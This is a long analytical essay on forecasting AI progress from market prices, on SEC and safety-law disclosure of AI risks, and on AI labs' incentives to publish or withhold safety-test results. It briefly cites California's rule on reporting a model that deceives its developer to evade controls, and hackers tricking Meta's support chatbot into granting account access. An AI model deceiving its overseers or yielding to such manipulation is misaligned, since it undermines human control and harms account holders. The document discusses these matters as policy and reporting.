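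AI systems proved major theorems and set new benchmark records during those weeks. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) describes how far they had already come. In September OpenAI published an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth a million dollars. By October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

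Bomey gives many other reasons for the fall. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had left because of a personal scandal, and on November 20 Reuters reported that the US securities regulator was investigating the company's accounting. Credit was tightening, and investors doubted that companies could keep spending so much on AI. In the midterm elections, voters had backed moratoriums on new data centres. Politicians from both parties were scrutinising the controls on chip exports, which could reduce Nvidia's sales.

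None of this was evidence that AI models had become less capable or were improving more slowly. Nvidia itself had just reported strong earnings and raised its forecast of 2027 revenue. The shares had already fallen about 39 percent before losing another 14 percent on November 20, so no single day's news can explain the decline.

Investors may have already expected the breakthroughs, which would explain why the news didn't raise prices further. Nvidia's shares were at a record high on October 6, shortly after OpenAI published the Navier–Stokes solution, which fits this explanation. If so, forecasters cannot use later price changes to tell whether progress is continuing.

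Some of the bad news concerned future capability, which is a better reason to use share prices in forecasts. If voters block data centres and lenders withdraw, developers may have less computing power in 2028 than they planned, and a fall in Nvidia's shares could be a reasonable early sign of that. But forecasters can instead look at building permits and loan terms, which aren't affected by unrelated news such as reports about a chief executive's private life.

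### Bets on release dates

Prediction markets avoid much of this noise because each contract pays out on one stated event. If a contract pays $1 when OpenAI releases a certain model by the end of June, and it trades at 70 cents, traders put the probability at roughly 70 percent. Most such contracts concern a date or a ranking, so their prices can accurately forecast when a model will come out without indicating what it can do.

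*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, finds that prediction markets react faster than annual surveys and have a strong record on precise, short-term questions. Their accuracy depends on how much people trade. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) compares the exchanges Kalshi and Polymarket with poll-based forecasting models. In the US presidential race, every market-based forecast was more accurate than every poll-based one. But Kalshi's markets on individual House districts ran for only six days and attracted little trading, which made them less accurate.

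Long-term questions about AI also attract little trading, partly because a bet ties up money until the question is settled. Suppose a trader is certain that an event will happen by 2036, and the exchange pays no interest. If safe bonds yield 5 percent, 61 cents invested in bonds grows to $1 in ten years. The trader has no reason to pay more than 61 cents for the $1 contract, so the price can be far below the probability that well-informed people would give.

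The wording of a prediction market's question can also bias its forecast. An exchange needs a definition of general AI that it can check, and a narrow definition is easier for an AI system to meet. The review suggests that this makes prediction markets forecast earlier dates for general AI than surveys with broader definitions do.

Insiders are a particular concern in markets on product launches, because hundreds of employees may know the date. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* reports that the data company Unusual Whales flagged 77 suspicious positions in 60 Polymarket accounts, including bets on the release dates of GPT-5 and the video generator Sora. Before OpenAI launched its web browser in 2025, 13 new accounts bet a total of $309,486 on the launch date. OpenAI has since fired an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets, according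 to Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. US authorities have also charged a Google engineer with making more than $1 million on Polymarket by using inside knowledge of what people were searching for (ABC News' *Google information security engineer charged with using inside information to make $1M* (2026)).

Insider trading can make a price more accurate, and prediction market operators at first signalled they would welcome it. But it helps a forecaster only if the insiders trade early. All 13 accounts in the browser case were less than 40 hours old when OpenAI unveiled the product, so their bets gave forecasters less than 40 hours to prepare. Insiders can also drive away other traders, who don't want to bet against people who know the answer. An employee with influence over a launch could also bet on a delay and then cause one.

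Long-term markets with little trading are also vulnerable to manipulation. According to the review, people with a stake in AI companies may want to move the price to support a story about how soon advanced AI will arrive. Moving the price costs less when other people trade less.

### Futures on AI labs

The prices of pre-IPO futures, such as those on OpenAI and Anthropic, depend on more than a release date. A breakthrough at OpenAI should raise the price of the OpenAI contract, but so should a large new customer or a victory in court.

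These contracts mostly reflect a lab's position relative to its rivals. When Kimi K3 came out, customers gained another highly capable model, and the contracts on both American labs fell. A forecaster who treated the contracts as a measure of general AI capability would have wrongly concluded that it had declined.

Trading in these contracts may be thin, and Taboga cautions against comparing their returns directly with those of ordinary shares. Insiders could also distort the prices. An employee who has tested an unreleased model could trade on that knowledge through an account that is hard to trace. Employees and early investors who cannot yet sell their shares could sell futures to protect themselves against a fall, which would push the price down without any news about the lab's models.

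Heavier trading removes only part of the problem. Anthropic's shares reached $115.10 on the day it listed in November 2026 and closed at $88.91 the next day, a fall of 23 percent, although its models were as capable as before.

### Growth implied by AI investment

Technology companies commit money to data centres years before they know what the resulting models can do. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) uses this spending to infer how much more productive the companies expect AI to be. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle together invested $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025, and were on course for about $755 billion in 2026.

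In the model, a company's ideal stock of capital grows in proportion to productivity. Wachter and Wachter assume that a quarter of AI equipment wears out each year, so the $155 billion of 2022 was just enough to maintain a stock worth K = $620 billion. If productivity jumps by a factor b, the companies must replace the first year's wear (0.25K), expand the stock from K to bK, and then replace the wear on the larger stock for three years (0.75bK). Their total spending over the four years is

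I = K(0.25 + b − 1 + 0.75b)

Spending from 2024 to 2027 comes to $2,452 billion, which gives b ≈ 2.7, so the companies would be losing money on the investment if AI had become less productive than that multiple. More than two-fifths of the total is an estimate for 2027, for which none of the five companies had issued formal guidance. If they spent only as much in 2027 as in 2026, b would be about 2.4.

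A single jump of this size adds 5 percentage points to GDP by 2030. Wachter and Wachter then allow for further jumps in 2029 and 2030, each with a 50 percent chance. If both happen, the extra growth is 58 points. They chose 50 percent because it represents maximum uncertainty, and they point to the wide spread of existing forecasts, including those on Metaculus. The range from 5 to 58 points therefore depends a good deal on that assumption and isn't independent evidence about whether more breakthroughs are coming.

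Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that the spending reveals only what managers believe. The managers may be overinvesting in a bubble, like the companies that laid too much fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s. They may also be in a race where each company invests as if it will win most of the market, although only a few can. To allow for such a race, Wachter and Wachter repeat the calculation as if each company expected to be the sole survivor. The implied jump is still 2.0 for Amazon and as high as 6.1 for Oracle. Managers could also be too cautious, in which case the true jump would be larger.

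Investment plans aren't traded, so thin trading can't distort them, but companies update them only every few months. The plans are useful because insiders set them. Managers at Alphabet, for example, can see unreleased models and customers' orders. But managers may also announce large plans to impress shareholders or discourage competitors, which would make the plans a less reliable measure.

The model uses the S&P 500 only for the years after 2030. In May 2026 the index had a dividend yield of 1.06 percent. If investors require a real return of about 8 percent, dividends must grow by roughly 7 percent a year to justify the price. A jump by a factor of 2.7 adds 170 percent, so a 4 percent chance of such a jump each year would produce average growth of about 7 percent. Wachter and Wachter use this 4 percent as the long-run probability of another AI boom.

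The S&P 500 is among the hardest assets for insiders to manipulate, but its price has little effect on this calculation. The result depends mostly on what one assumes about investors' required return, which nobody can observe. If the index fell 11.6 percent, as it did in autumn 2026, the implied chance of a boom would drop by less than a tenth of a percentage point. If investors required a 7 percent return instead of 8, it would drop by 0.6 points. The dividend yield also leaves out the money companies return by buying back their own shares. If buybacks added 1.5 percentage points to the yield, the implied chance would be nearer 3 percent.

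### Productivity gains implied by share prices

Borri and colleagues cite work by Blumenfeld, Hazell, Lian and Schaab (2026), who measure how firms' shares move with an index of AI shares and infer from this how much the market expects AI to raise the productivity of software engineers.

For example, a firm might make $100 million a year in profit and pay its software engineers $50 million. If investors come to expect that AI will let the firm do the same engineering work for 20 percent less, its expected profit rises by $10 million, and its shares should gain 10 percent relative to those of a firm with no engineers. An analyst who saw that 10 percent gain could work backwards to the expected saving of 20 percent. But competition may force the firm to pass the saving on to its customers. Its shares would then hardly rise, and the calculation would understate the gain in productivity.

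Shares in large companies trade heavily, and insider-trading laws apply to them, so this measure is harder to distort than a bet on a launch date. Its main weakness is the AI index. In autumn 2026 a scandal and an accounting investigation helped push AI shares down. If shares in firms with many engineers fell too, a forecaster using such an index could mistake a general sell-off for doubts about AI coding tools.

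The relationship between AI and software shares can also change quickly. Borri and colleagues estimate how shares in about 140 companies that sell software by subscription respond in weeks when measured AI use grows one standard deviation faster than usual. Over the whole sample, which starts in 2024, the shares gained 0.18 percent in such a week after allowing for the market, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the last quarter of the sample, in early 2026, they gained a clearly significant 0.96 percent. A forecaster who had estimated the relationship in 2025 would have misjudged how the shares responded in early 2026.

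### What a price signal has to beat

Forecasters set a reasonably high standard for market prices to beat over short periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares survey forecasts with results on several benchmarks. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely difficult math problems, the median forecast was 40 percent and the best result was 40.7 percent. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, the median forecast was 60 percent and the best result was 72.6 percent. The largest error was on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

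Over longer periods, forecasters did much worse. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions and found that almost everyone had expected too little:

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (competitive programming) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
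| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, in human working time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an unsolved problem such as a Millennium problem | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | OpenAI published the Navier–Stokes solution in September 2026 |

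Todd's two benchmark forecasts date from August 2025 and were more optimistic than most. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected to happen within six months generally took six to 18 months.

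Company leaders' relative success at forecasting suggests that people inside the labs knew something that outsiders didn't. A price that reflected this knowledge could be valuable, but the leaders had been making their predictions in public, so a forecaster could get much of the benefit by taking those predictions seriously and assuming somewhat later dates. Extending the faster benchmark trend that began in 2024 would also have worked well. Todd attributes much of his error to placing his forecasts about halfway between that trend and the older, slower one.

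No forecast based on prices has demonstrably done better. The studies of yields and share returns don't predict benchmark scores, and the further booms in Wachter and Wachter's scenarios cannot begin before 2029. A fair test would take a panel's forecast for a benchmark, adjust it for recent changes in yields or share prices using a rule fixed in advance, and check whether the adjusted forecast was more accurate. Because these prices are noisy, it would probably take many releases to detect any benefit.

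Good forecasts are also getting easier to get, so market prices have less to add. Alexander (2026) says in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that specialised AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. Prediction markets cover few topics, but anyone can put almost any question to an AI forecaster, which can use market prices along with other information. Alexander cautions that researchers still need to learn how well these systems do on less conventional questions, such as what would happen if another event occurred first.

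Prices might be more useful for forecasts decades ahead, where forecasters have no track record. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that superforecasters and experts still disagreed substantially about AI risk after months of structured debate. Long-term interest rates at least combine the views of people with a lot of money at stake. But each rate is a single number that reflects views on growth, inflation and government debt as well as AI, which makes the views on AI hard to isolate.

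AI capability can also rise for years without much effect on economic growth. Most forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by late 2026, and Todd reports that they were right, even though AI had become far more capable than they predicted. Bond investors who forecast the economy perfectly over those 18 months would have had no reason to move prices when AI began solving problems that researchers had expected to remain open until the 2050s.

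## What listed companies must tell investors about AI risk

Share prices can reflect a risk from AI only if investors know about it. Much of what they know about a listed company comes from documents the company must file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC has no separate disclosure rules for AI, so companies apply general rules about what matters to investors. A company can follow those rules and still say nothing about harm its AI systems do to other people.

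### Annual reports and Form 8-K

A company listed in the United States publishes an annual report, usually on Form 10-K, and shorter quarterly reports on Form 10-Q. The SEC's Regulation S-K lists what such filings must contain. Its Item 105 requires a "Risk Factors" section that discusses the material factors that make the company's shares speculative or risky, each under a heading that describes the risk. The SEC discourages generic warnings but allows them at the end of the section, according to *Recent Cases Clarify When Risk Disclosures Trigger Liability*, a guide by the law firm Katten.

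Companies must announce some events on Form 8-K, usually within four business days, rather than wait for their next regular report. Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, explain that some items on the form, such as bankruptcy, apply automatically, while others apply only if the company judges the event to be material. Cyberattacks have had their own item, 1.05, since 2023. It applies only to material attacks, and the four days begin when the company decides that an attack is material, which may be well after it discovers the attack. AI incidents have no item of their own, but a company can voluntarily report one under Item 8.01, a catch-all.

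### Material to whom?

Under a 1976 Supreme Court decision, information is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. For uncertain events, companies have to weigh the probability against the size of the effect. Suppose an AI system has a 5 percent chance of causing a $2 billion lawsuit, an expected cost of $100 million. That is a tenth of the value of a $1 billion company, which should almost certainly warn its investors, but only about 0.003 percent of the value of a $3 trillion company, which probably doesn't need to. There is no fixed threshold, though, and a small sum can still be material, for example if it conceals something illegal.

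This standard is called financial materiality. European sustainability rules use double materiality, under which companies must also report serious effects on people and the environment, even if those effects never cost the company anything. For example, Google made search changes that cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites. Alphabet would only have to consider what this might cost the company under financial materiality, but would also have to consider the damage to the news sites and their readers under double materiality.

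Defenders of financial materiality expect serious harms to cost the company money eventually, but this is doubtful when the victims are scattered. Double materiality may not lead companies to report many AI harms either. Allmendinger and colleagues note that none of the ten topics in the European reporting standards is specifically about AI. They also cite evidence that companies applying the standards are less likely to treat harm to affected communities as material than harm to workers or consumers.

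US policy is moving away from double materiality. In May, the SEC (2026) proposed rescinding its climate disclosure rules, and its chairman, Paul Atkins, called materiality the "North Star" of disclosure.

### Silence and half-truths

US law treats omitting information differently from giving a misleading account of it. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that shareholders cannot sue over a pure omission under the main anti-fraud rule, even if the company was required to disclose the information. The SEC can still enforce the disclosure requirement.

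A company takes a greater legal risk if it warns that something *could* happen when it already has. Facebook paid $100 million in 2019 to settle SEC charges that it had misled investors about the misuse of user data. Altaba, formerly Yahoo, paid $35 million in 2018 over a data breach. One federal appeals court has also let shareholders bring such a claim against Facebook. Other appeals courts are less receptive to these claims, and the Supreme Court has left the question open.

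A broad warning, by contrast, takes little effort to write and can help the company defend itself if its shares later fall. Companies therefore have much more reason to list many vague risks than to describe a particular failure in detail. Jones Day's *SEC Outlines 2026 Disclosure Reform Priorities* (2026) reports that Atkins and a senior SEC official consider risk factors excessively long and defensive. One remedy they suggested is a standard list of baseline risks, so that companies would write only about the risks particular to them.

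The SEC's enforcement director, David Woodcock, said in October 2026 that the agency was examining whether AI companies' statements are accurate, but he did not name any companies (EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026)).

### Matching incidents to filings

Allmendinger and colleagues measured how often companies had warned investors about the kinds of harm their AI systems later caused. They drew 9,001 incidents from three public databases, covering January 2016 to September 2026. They also collected 18,229 SEC filings by 328 companies that had provided or used an AI system involved in at least one incident.

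The researchers used Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, to assign each incident to one of 24 risk types, such as discrimination or security vulnerabilities. These types subdivide the seven domains in the MIT AI Risk Repository. The model then looked for the same 24 types in every Risk Factors passage that mentioned AI. A second model repeated part of the work, a human coder checked 100 incidents and 100 passages, and agreement was high.

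For each incident, the researchers checked whether the company's filings already named that type of risk when the incident began, and whether its next regular report named the risk or the incident itself. Alphabet had warned of harmful AI content before its Gemini chatbot told a student to die, so that incident counts as disclosed before and after. Nothing in Alphabet's filings matched the Turkish news sites' loss of traffic.

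Only 1,901 incidents involved a company with filings both before and after. They divide as follows:

| Did the company name this type of risk? | Incidents | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither | 950 | 50.0% |

The results vary greatly with the kind of harm. "System failures" are errors, breakdowns and successful attacks on AI systems. "Representational harms" are mostly discrimination and toxic content that affect whole groups. "Social system harms" damage public information, democratic processes or the distribution of power.

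| Kind of harm | Incidents | Not disclosed | Change over time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System failures | 796 | 33% | From 61% in 2016–19 to 19% in 2024–26 |
| Representational harms | 203 | 60% | From 85% before 2024 to 3% since |
| Social system harms | 169 | 98% | From 99% before 2024 to 96% since |

Filings covered 67 percent of system failures but only 2 percent of harms to society. One would expect this gap if companies disclose the risks that might cost them money. A carmaker may face lawsuits and a recall when its driver-assistance system fails, but hardly anyone can sue when AI-generated falsehoods make the news less trustworthy. This could also explain why companies had not disclosed the risk in 42 percent of fraud cases, many of which involved criminals misusing a platform that US law largely shields from liability.

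Even companies that disclose a risk often describe it only as a danger to themselves. For 245 of the 383 disclosed incidents in the domain covering AI safety and system failures, the matching passages named no victim except the company.

A company's size and business also seem to affect disclosure. Tesla had already disclosed the relevant risk in 93 percent of its incidents, compared with 5 percent for Amazon (8 of 150) and 17 percent for Apple (12 of 72). A crash involving driver assistance threatens Tesla's main product, while the cost of one warehouse injury is tiny relative to Amazon's profits.

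### What companies changed afterwards

Companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or 1.7 percent. Where they had already disclosed the risk and continued to do so, they left the warning unchanged in 45 percent of cases and reworded it without adding anything about that type of risk in another 44 percent. For example, Meta warned in January 2026 about security weaknesses in its AI systems. In April, hackers tricked its AI support chatbot into giving them control of Instagram accounts, and Meta's next report revised the warning only in general terms.

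Companies don't usually start warning about an AI risk because it has just happened to them. Allmendinger and colleagues counted 972 occasions on which a company first disclosed a type of AI risk. Only 6 percent came within a year after an incident of that type at the same company. Of the 972, 94 percent came in 2023 or later, after the release of ChatGPT, which seems to have influenced what companies disclosed far more than their own incidents did.

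### How far to trust the match

The study sets a low bar for disclosure, because a filing only has to name the right type of risk to count as a match. Microsoft's sentence "AI algorithms may be flawed" counts as disclosing the risk that Bing's chatbot would make things up. In a sample of 94 matches, 89 of the passages described the harm that occurred, but nearly half of those were general statements about the company's AI or about a different system. If a match required specific information, fewer than half of the incidents would have followed a warning.

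The 98 percent figure for social harms is more sensitive to the method. It falls to 58 percent if a company gets credit for disclosing any risk in the same broad domain, of which there are seven, and to 33 percent if any warning about harm from AI counts. The researchers rightly reject these looser matches, since a company that warns about inaccurate chatbots has told investors little about damage to the news media. But the 98 percent figure partly reflects how narrow the categories are.

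Companies were only slightly better at warning about system failures than about their incidents in general, and they were much worse at warning about harms to society. In another check, the researchers randomly reassigned risk types among each company's incidents in the same year. Companies would then have disclosed 54 percent of system failures in advance, compared with the actual 62 percent. For social harms, the random figure was 29 percent and the actual figure was 1 percent.

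Five companies account for 76 percent of the matched incidents, and the databases over-represent events that English-language journalists cover. The researchers also don't know what each incident cost, so they can't tell whether an undisclosed risk was immaterial or the company failed to disclose something it should have.

Allmendinger and colleagues recommend that authorities fine companies for harming the public, so that such harms become financial risks the companies would have to disclose. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, can already fine online services up to 10 percent of their worldwide revenue.

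### What a general warning tells investors

If neither the company nor the press reports an incident, investors cannot react to it and an event study cannot include it. The incidents in the study did become public, mostly through the press, so investors could respond to them without a filing. But investors usually lacked information that only the company had, such as how many customers the failure affected and what it would cost to fix. Strauss and colleagues point out that share prices cannot be used to detect inadequate disclosure, because they reflect only what investors already know.

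Investors learn little from general warnings about AI risk because most large companies now give them. Allmendinger and colleagues cite figures from the Conference Board, a business research group, showing that 72 percent of S&P 500 companies named AI as a material risk in 2025, up from 12 percent in 2023.

Suppose one company in ten has a serious AI problem. In 2023, 60 percent of those companies and about 7 percent of the others warn about AI, which makes 12 percent overall. Half of the companies that warn then have a serious problem. In 2025, 95 percent of the companies with a problem and 69 percent of the others warn, or 72 percent overall. Now only 13 percent of the companies that warn have a serious problem, barely more than the 10 percent an investor would have assumed without reading any filings. (These proportions are invented, apart from the two totals.)

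Something similar happened with cybersecurity. Before 2011, companies that warned about cyber risks were more likely to suffer breaches later. That link weakened after SEC guidance that year led companies to include such warnings whether or not they were particularly exposed.

### An AI item on Form 8-K

Strauss and colleagues want companies to report AI incidents promptly. They collected 7,856 AI-related 8-K filings made by 1,741 companies between November 2022 and September 2025. An AI model classified the tone of the 7,440 filings with enough text:

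| Tone | Filings | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Positive | 4,952 | 66.6% |
| Negative | 1,367 | 18.4% |
| Neutral | 1,121 | 15.1% |

Most of the filings concerned commercial matters such as partnerships and computing contracts, and few mentioned safety. Companies may have had more good news to report, so this doesn't prove that they were hiding bad news. Amazon, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet together made fewer than 1 percent of the filings.

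The proposed item would work like the one for cyberattacks. A company would have to report an AI incident that materially affected its operations, customers, compliance or finances. Strauss and colleagues give as examples a model that misprices loans, an outage that interrupts a service, and suddenly losing access to another company's model that a product depends on. They also want SEC guidance on which AI risks are material, and an annual section on how the company uses and oversees AI.

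There is some evidence that such requirements can change behaviour. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a study that found injuries at US mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. Strauss and colleagues believe the cyber rule has made reports faster and easier to compare, but the only source they cite for this is the 2023 rule itself.

AI incidents are harder to define than cyberattacks, which are distinct events. A lending model may become less accurate over a year, and the bank may not know whether the cause is the model, its data or the economy. Strauss and colleagues acknowledge that it can be difficult to establish what caused an AI failure.

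The new item would also do little to close the largest gap in disclosure. Companies would have to report an incident only if it materially affected their own business, so Alphabet still wouldn't have to report the Turkish news sites' loss of traffic. The same test would apply to a newly discovered dangerous capability. The item would probably matter most at smaller companies, where one failure can be large relative to profits. It would also give researchers dated incidents that don't depend on press coverage, which event studies need.

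The proposal would apply only to companies that report to the SEC. When Strauss and colleagues wrote, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic did, though Anthropic has since listed its shares. A private company must start reporting once it has 2,000 shareholders, up from 500 before a 2012 law. That law also excludes employees who received shares as pay from the count. An investment vehicle that pools money from many people counts as one shareholder. Strauss and colleagues would count each of those people, to make it harder for large AI companies to stay private.

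### Why the SEC has declined

In December 2025 the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee recommended that companies define what they mean by AI, describe how their boards oversee it, and report its material effects on operations and consumers. SEC Commissioner Caroline Crenshaw called the recommendation very helpful in *Remarks at the Meeting of the Investor Advisory Committee* (2025). SEC Chairman Atkins disagreed. In *Remarks At The Investor Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025), he argued that existing rules already require companies to disclose material effects of AI, and that the SEC should not write new requirements for every "new thing". In a later speech, quoted in Gunderson Dettmer's *SEC Chair Outlines AI Vision in First Dedicated Address*, he warned that large amounts of extra information can obscure what matters.

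Atkins is right that a company must already disclose a material AI risk in its annual report, and the experience with cyber warnings after 2011 supports his concern about clutter. But his argument is weaker against an incident item than against more risk factors, because a report that something has happened is much more informative than a warning that it might. Under the existing rules, a company can also often wait until its next regular report to discuss an AI failure. That wait may get longer under a plan to let companies replace their three quarterly reports with one half-yearly report (RegAlert, *SEC Proposes Amendments to Permit Optional Semiannual Reporting by Public Companies*, 2026). Strauss and colleagues argue that companies should have to report important events more promptly in return for dropping quarterly reports.

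The cyber rule has also drawn opposition. In May 2025 five banking associations asked the SEC to rescind Item 1.05, according to LexBlog, arguing partly that public reports conflict with confidential reporting to other authorities. LexBlog also says that industry associations objected in a 2026 letter that the annual cyber section gives one risk more weight than all the others. Both objections would apply to AI disclosure. The confidentiality objection is particularly strong when a public report would reveal a weakness to attackers before the company has fixed it.

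The SEC may still regulate what companies call AI. Bramwell (2026), in *Trump Says SEC Plans to Mandate Use of ‘Super Intelligence’ Term*, reports that President Trump wants to rename artificial intelligence and said the SEC planned to make the new term mandatory. The change would not give investors any more information about the risks.

### Safety reports in California and the EU

California and the European Union require some AI developers to report on safety, whether or not the information matters to investors. California's Senate Bill 53, signed in September 2025, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest duties apply to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The EU AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", and it presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations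 pose such a risk. A voluntary code of practice describes how these developers can comply.

| Rule | What a company must report | Deadline | Who receives the report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | A cyberattack material to investors | Four business days after the company judges it material | The public |
| California's Senate Bill 53 | A critical safety incident, such as loss of control of a model that causes injury | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | State authorities |
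| EU code of practice | A serious incident involving a model with systemic risk | Initial report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities |

These rules can require reports about events that have no obvious effect on profits. In California, a developer must report when a model deceives it to evade the developer's controls, if this happens outside a test and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Under US securities rules, the same event is material only if it is important to investors, perhaps because it delays a profitable product. An outage that costs a software company a tenth of its annual revenue may be highly material without being a safety incident under either law.

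The safety laws also apply to private companies such as OpenAI, which doesn't file with the SEC. But investors never see many of the safety reports. California keeps incident reports confidential and publishes only anonymised summaries. Allmendinger and colleagues note that providers of high-risk systems under the EU AI Act report serious incidents to authorities, not the public. Confidentiality makes it easier for a developer to describe a weakness candidly before fixing it, but share prices cannot respond to reports that investors don't see.

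Large AI developers in California must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, for each new frontier model, a report summarising their assessment of those risks. They may leave out trade secrets and details that would endanger security. Investors can read these documents, but the documents need not estimate what a failed safety test would cost or how long it might delay a release. A listed developer must decide for itself whether a finding in a safety report is material to its shareholders.

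## Whether share prices shape what AI companies announce

The law usually lets AI companies decide when to release a model, how impressive to make it sound and whether to publish a worrying test result. If investors react to what a company announces, its managers have a reason to consider the share price before announcing it. Since the early 1980s, economists have modeled when a company gains by hiding bad news and when hiding it is pointless.

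### Why silence can count as bad news

Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) showed that companies may reveal everything they know even if no rule requires it. Both papers assume that a company can keep quiet but can't lie, and that investors know it has something to reveal.

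Suppose a lab has tested a new model for dangerous behaviour, with four equally likely results. The lab is worth $100 billion if the test finds nothing, $90 billion if it finds a minor problem, $70 billion if it finds a serious one, and $60 billion if the problem is bad enough to stop the release. If labs never published such results, investors would value every lab at the average, $80 billion. Labs worth $100 billion or $90 billion would then publish to raise their valuations. Investors would realise that only labs with the two worst results were withholding them, and would value those labs at $65 billion. A lab worth $70 billion would therefore gain by publishing too. That would leave only labs with the worst result, which investors would value at $60 billion whether or not they published.

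This chain breaks if investors don't know whether the lab has a result at all. Ronald Dye analysed this case in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the lab never ran the test, and that it can't prove it didn't. An untested lab is worth $80 billion on average. There is also a 25 percent chance that the lab ran the test and got one of the two bad results, which are worth $65 billion on average. If labs with bad results keep quiet, a silent lab is worth

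(0.50 × 80 + 0.25 × 65) / 0.75 = $75 billion

Both labs with bad results prefer this to the price they would get by publishing, so they do keep quiet.

Robert Verrecchia, in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983), showed that bad news also stays hidden if publishing is costly. Suppose everyone knows that the lab ran the test, but publishing the result would cost it $15 billion because rivals could learn from the details. A lab worth $70 billion would be left with $55 billion after publishing, so it prefers to be valued at $65 billion together with the worst lab. The table shows the lab's value to investors in each case, in billions of dollars:

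| Test result | True value | Investors know it tested | Investors aren't sure it tested | Publishing costs $15 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing found | 100 | 100 (publishes) | 100 (publishes) | 85 (publishes) |
| Minor problem | 90 | 90 (publishes) | 90 (publishes) | 75 (publishes) |
| Serious problem | 70 | 70 (publishes) | 75 (silent) | 65 (silent) |
| Release-stopping problem | 60 | 60 (silent) | 75 (silent) | 65 (silent) |
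| No test | 80 | – | 75 (silent) | – |

When investors aren't sure whether a lab ran the test, they value the lab with the worst result at $15 billion more if it stays silent than if it discloses the result. The same uncertainty leads them to value honest labs that never ran the test at $5 billion less than they are worth.

Outsiders can therefore learn more from a lab's silence if they know which tests it has run. If investors thought there was a 90 percent chance that the lab had tested, only the lab with the worst result would keep quiet, and they would value a silent lab at about $66 billion. So requiring labs to run a test, or having an outside evaluator confirm that they ran it, can reveal bad results even if labs don't have to publish them.

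### Four decisions for an AI lab

A lab may delay a model because it failed a safety test, because computing power is short or because the model is disappointing. Outsiders can't easily tell these reasons apart, so a lab can delay a model without revealing that it failed a test. Labs also have a reason to release a good model before they raise money. Andrews and Farboodi compared release dates with other market events, but not with the developers' own fundraising.

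Grossman and Milgrom assume that companies can't lie, but this may not hold when a lab chooses how strongly to describe a capability. Users can check a released model within hours, which limits how much a lab gains by overstating the model's abilities. Claims about unreleased models, or about how much AI will speed up the lab's own research, are much harder to check.

Publishing evidence of a dangerous capability has the kind of drawback Verrecchia described, since the details may help attackers as well as rivals. This is often a good reason to withhold them, but companies can also use it as an excuse, because outsiders can't judge how useful the missing details would be to an attacker.

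Dye's model fits failures best, since outsiders often don't know whether a lab that reports no failures has hidden some or had none to report.

### When a warning raises the price

When a lab warns that its model is dangerous, investors also learn that the model is powerful. Suppose a lab is worth $150 billion if its new model is far ahead of its rivals' and $100 billion if it isn't. Investors think the chances are even, so they value the lab at $125 billion. The lab then announces that the model can break into well-defended computer systems. Investors now think it is 90 percent likely that the model is far ahead, which by itself would raise the lab's value to $145 billion. They also expect the danger to cost the lab $10 billion through a slower release, extra security and lawsuits. The lab's value therefore rises to $135 billion, an increase of 8 percent.

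If investors had already been 90 percent sure that the model was far ahead, they would have learned nothing about its power from the same warning. The lab's value would have fallen from $145 billion to $135 billion, or about 7 percent.

Some people call warnings from AI labs marketing, while others call them honesty that costs the labs money. Both could be right, about different labs or different years. A little-known lab has more to gain from announcing that its model is frightening than a lab whose lead everyone accepts. A warning is also better evidence of sincerity when the lab could expect to lose money by giving it.

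### What investors pay for AI claims

Companies have an incentive to exaggerate only if investors reward the claim, and in some booms investors have paid high prices for claims with little substance. Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau (2001), in *A Rose.com by Any Other Name*, studied companies that changed their names to internet-style "dotcom" names in the late 1990s. The companies' shares earned abnormal returns of about 74 percent over the ten days around the announcement, regardless of how much of their business involved the internet.

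An event study of Japanese companies found no significant share price gains after announcements about language models. This is some evidence that investors don't automatically reward companies for mentioning the technology, although share prices are noisy enough to hide a gain of a percent or two.

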